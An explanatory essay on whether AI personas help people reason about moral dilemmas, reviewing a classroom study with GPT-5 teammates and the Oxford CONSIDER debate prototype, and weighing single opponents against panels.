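A panel of personas might help someone reason even if its output is no better reasoned than a single answer. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) studied 217 students in 93 groups, with at most one persona per group. Thirty-one groups had three students. The others had two students and a GPT-5 persona that posed as a third. The persona was either supportive and built consensus (29 groups) or contrarian and questioned ideas (33 groups). Fewer than 30% of the students in the AI groups detected the AI.

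The groups had ten minutes to discuss whether a self-driving car should protect its passenger, swerve to save ten pedestrians, or choose at random. Each student individually gave a decision and reasons before and after the discussion. The researchers measured argument quality as the share of a student's claims that included a reason or a qualification.

| Group | Claims with a reason or qualification | Topic drift |
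|---|---|---|
| Students only | 0.76 | 6.48 |
| With contrarian AI | 0.77 | 4.72 |
| With supportive AI | 0.86 | 4.16 |

The supportive persona improved the students' arguments, although the evidence is modest (p = 0.028). The contrarian persona made no difference to this measure. Jin and colleagues suggest it broadened the moral discussion instead, but their word counts are weak evidence for this, because the only significant relative increase was in language about care, which was already the most common moral concern in every condition.

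Both kinds of AI group stayed closer to their original topics. That could mean better focus or less exploration, and it could also come from having two students in the conversation instead of three. Overall, 20.5% of participants changed their decision, with no significant difference between conditions. The personas also had no clear effect on how complex the students' later justifications were.

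The experiment had no group with an AI teammate without a particular persona, so it can't separate the effect of the persona from the effect of adding GPT-5. It also varied conversational style rather than moral outlook, so it can't show what a utilitarian or landlord persona would have contributed. Its results do count against the assumption that a dissenting voice improves reasoning more than an encouraging one.

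### One opposing view or many

CONSIDER, a prototype from the University of Oxford, uses a single opponent. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, designed it for divisive subjects such as abortion and immigration. A conversation has five stages:

1. The user picks a topic and narrows it to a concrete question.
2. The system asks for the user's view, the reasons for it and how strongly the user holds it, then writes a summary for the user to correct.
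3. A separate model call writes a profile of an opposing position, with its core values and the commitments it won't give up.
4. The system argues from that profile and tries to establish whether the disagreement concerns facts or values.
5. The user receives an analysis of where the two positions agreed and differed.

Writing the profile before the argument starts is sensible because the opponent could otherwise drift towards the user's wording or become a crude reversal of it. Dana could do the same by having the model write out the landlord's position in full before she argues with it.

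The design follows John Stuart Mill's case for listening to opponents. They may be right, they may hold part of the truth, and even a mistaken opponent can help people understand their own view better. None of these benefits requires the user to become more moderate, so Hohnen-Ford and colleagues don't treat moderation as success.

Sixteen experts who tried the CONSIDER prototype worried that users might treat the exchange as a contest, become more entrenched in their views, or come to prefer it to arguing with people. They also worried that the opposing profiles could give an impression of pluralism while drawing on a narrow set of values. The researchers haven't yet tested whether CONSIDER helps anyone clarify their values.

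Debating a single opponent leaves time to follow an argument through several replies, but the result depends heavily on who the opponent is. If Dana is inclined to lie for Luis and the opponent insists on reporting the missed rent, they might both overlook the option of explaining that Luis had lost his job. A larger panel is more likely to include that option, but ten personas with three points each would give her 30 points to read, many of them repeated. Readers also found Russo and colleagues' merged replies no more useful than ordinary ones, so breadth alone may have limited appeal.

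Either arrangement can create false balance. On a panel of six, a persona who recommends lying because nobody will find out gets as much space as one with a serious argument. In a two-sided exchange, the opponent gets half the conversation however weak its case. An equal split is reasonable for CONSIDER's topics, where coherent moral views support both sides, but it would be misleading for a question like whether cruelty is wrong.

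Dana would probably do best to ask for a list of considerations, remove the duplicates, and keep those that might change her decision, then argue with the strongest position against her own. Whether this works better than a panel is an open question. An experiment could test it by giving people a list, one opponent, or six personas, then asking them a week later to explain the best case against their own decision.
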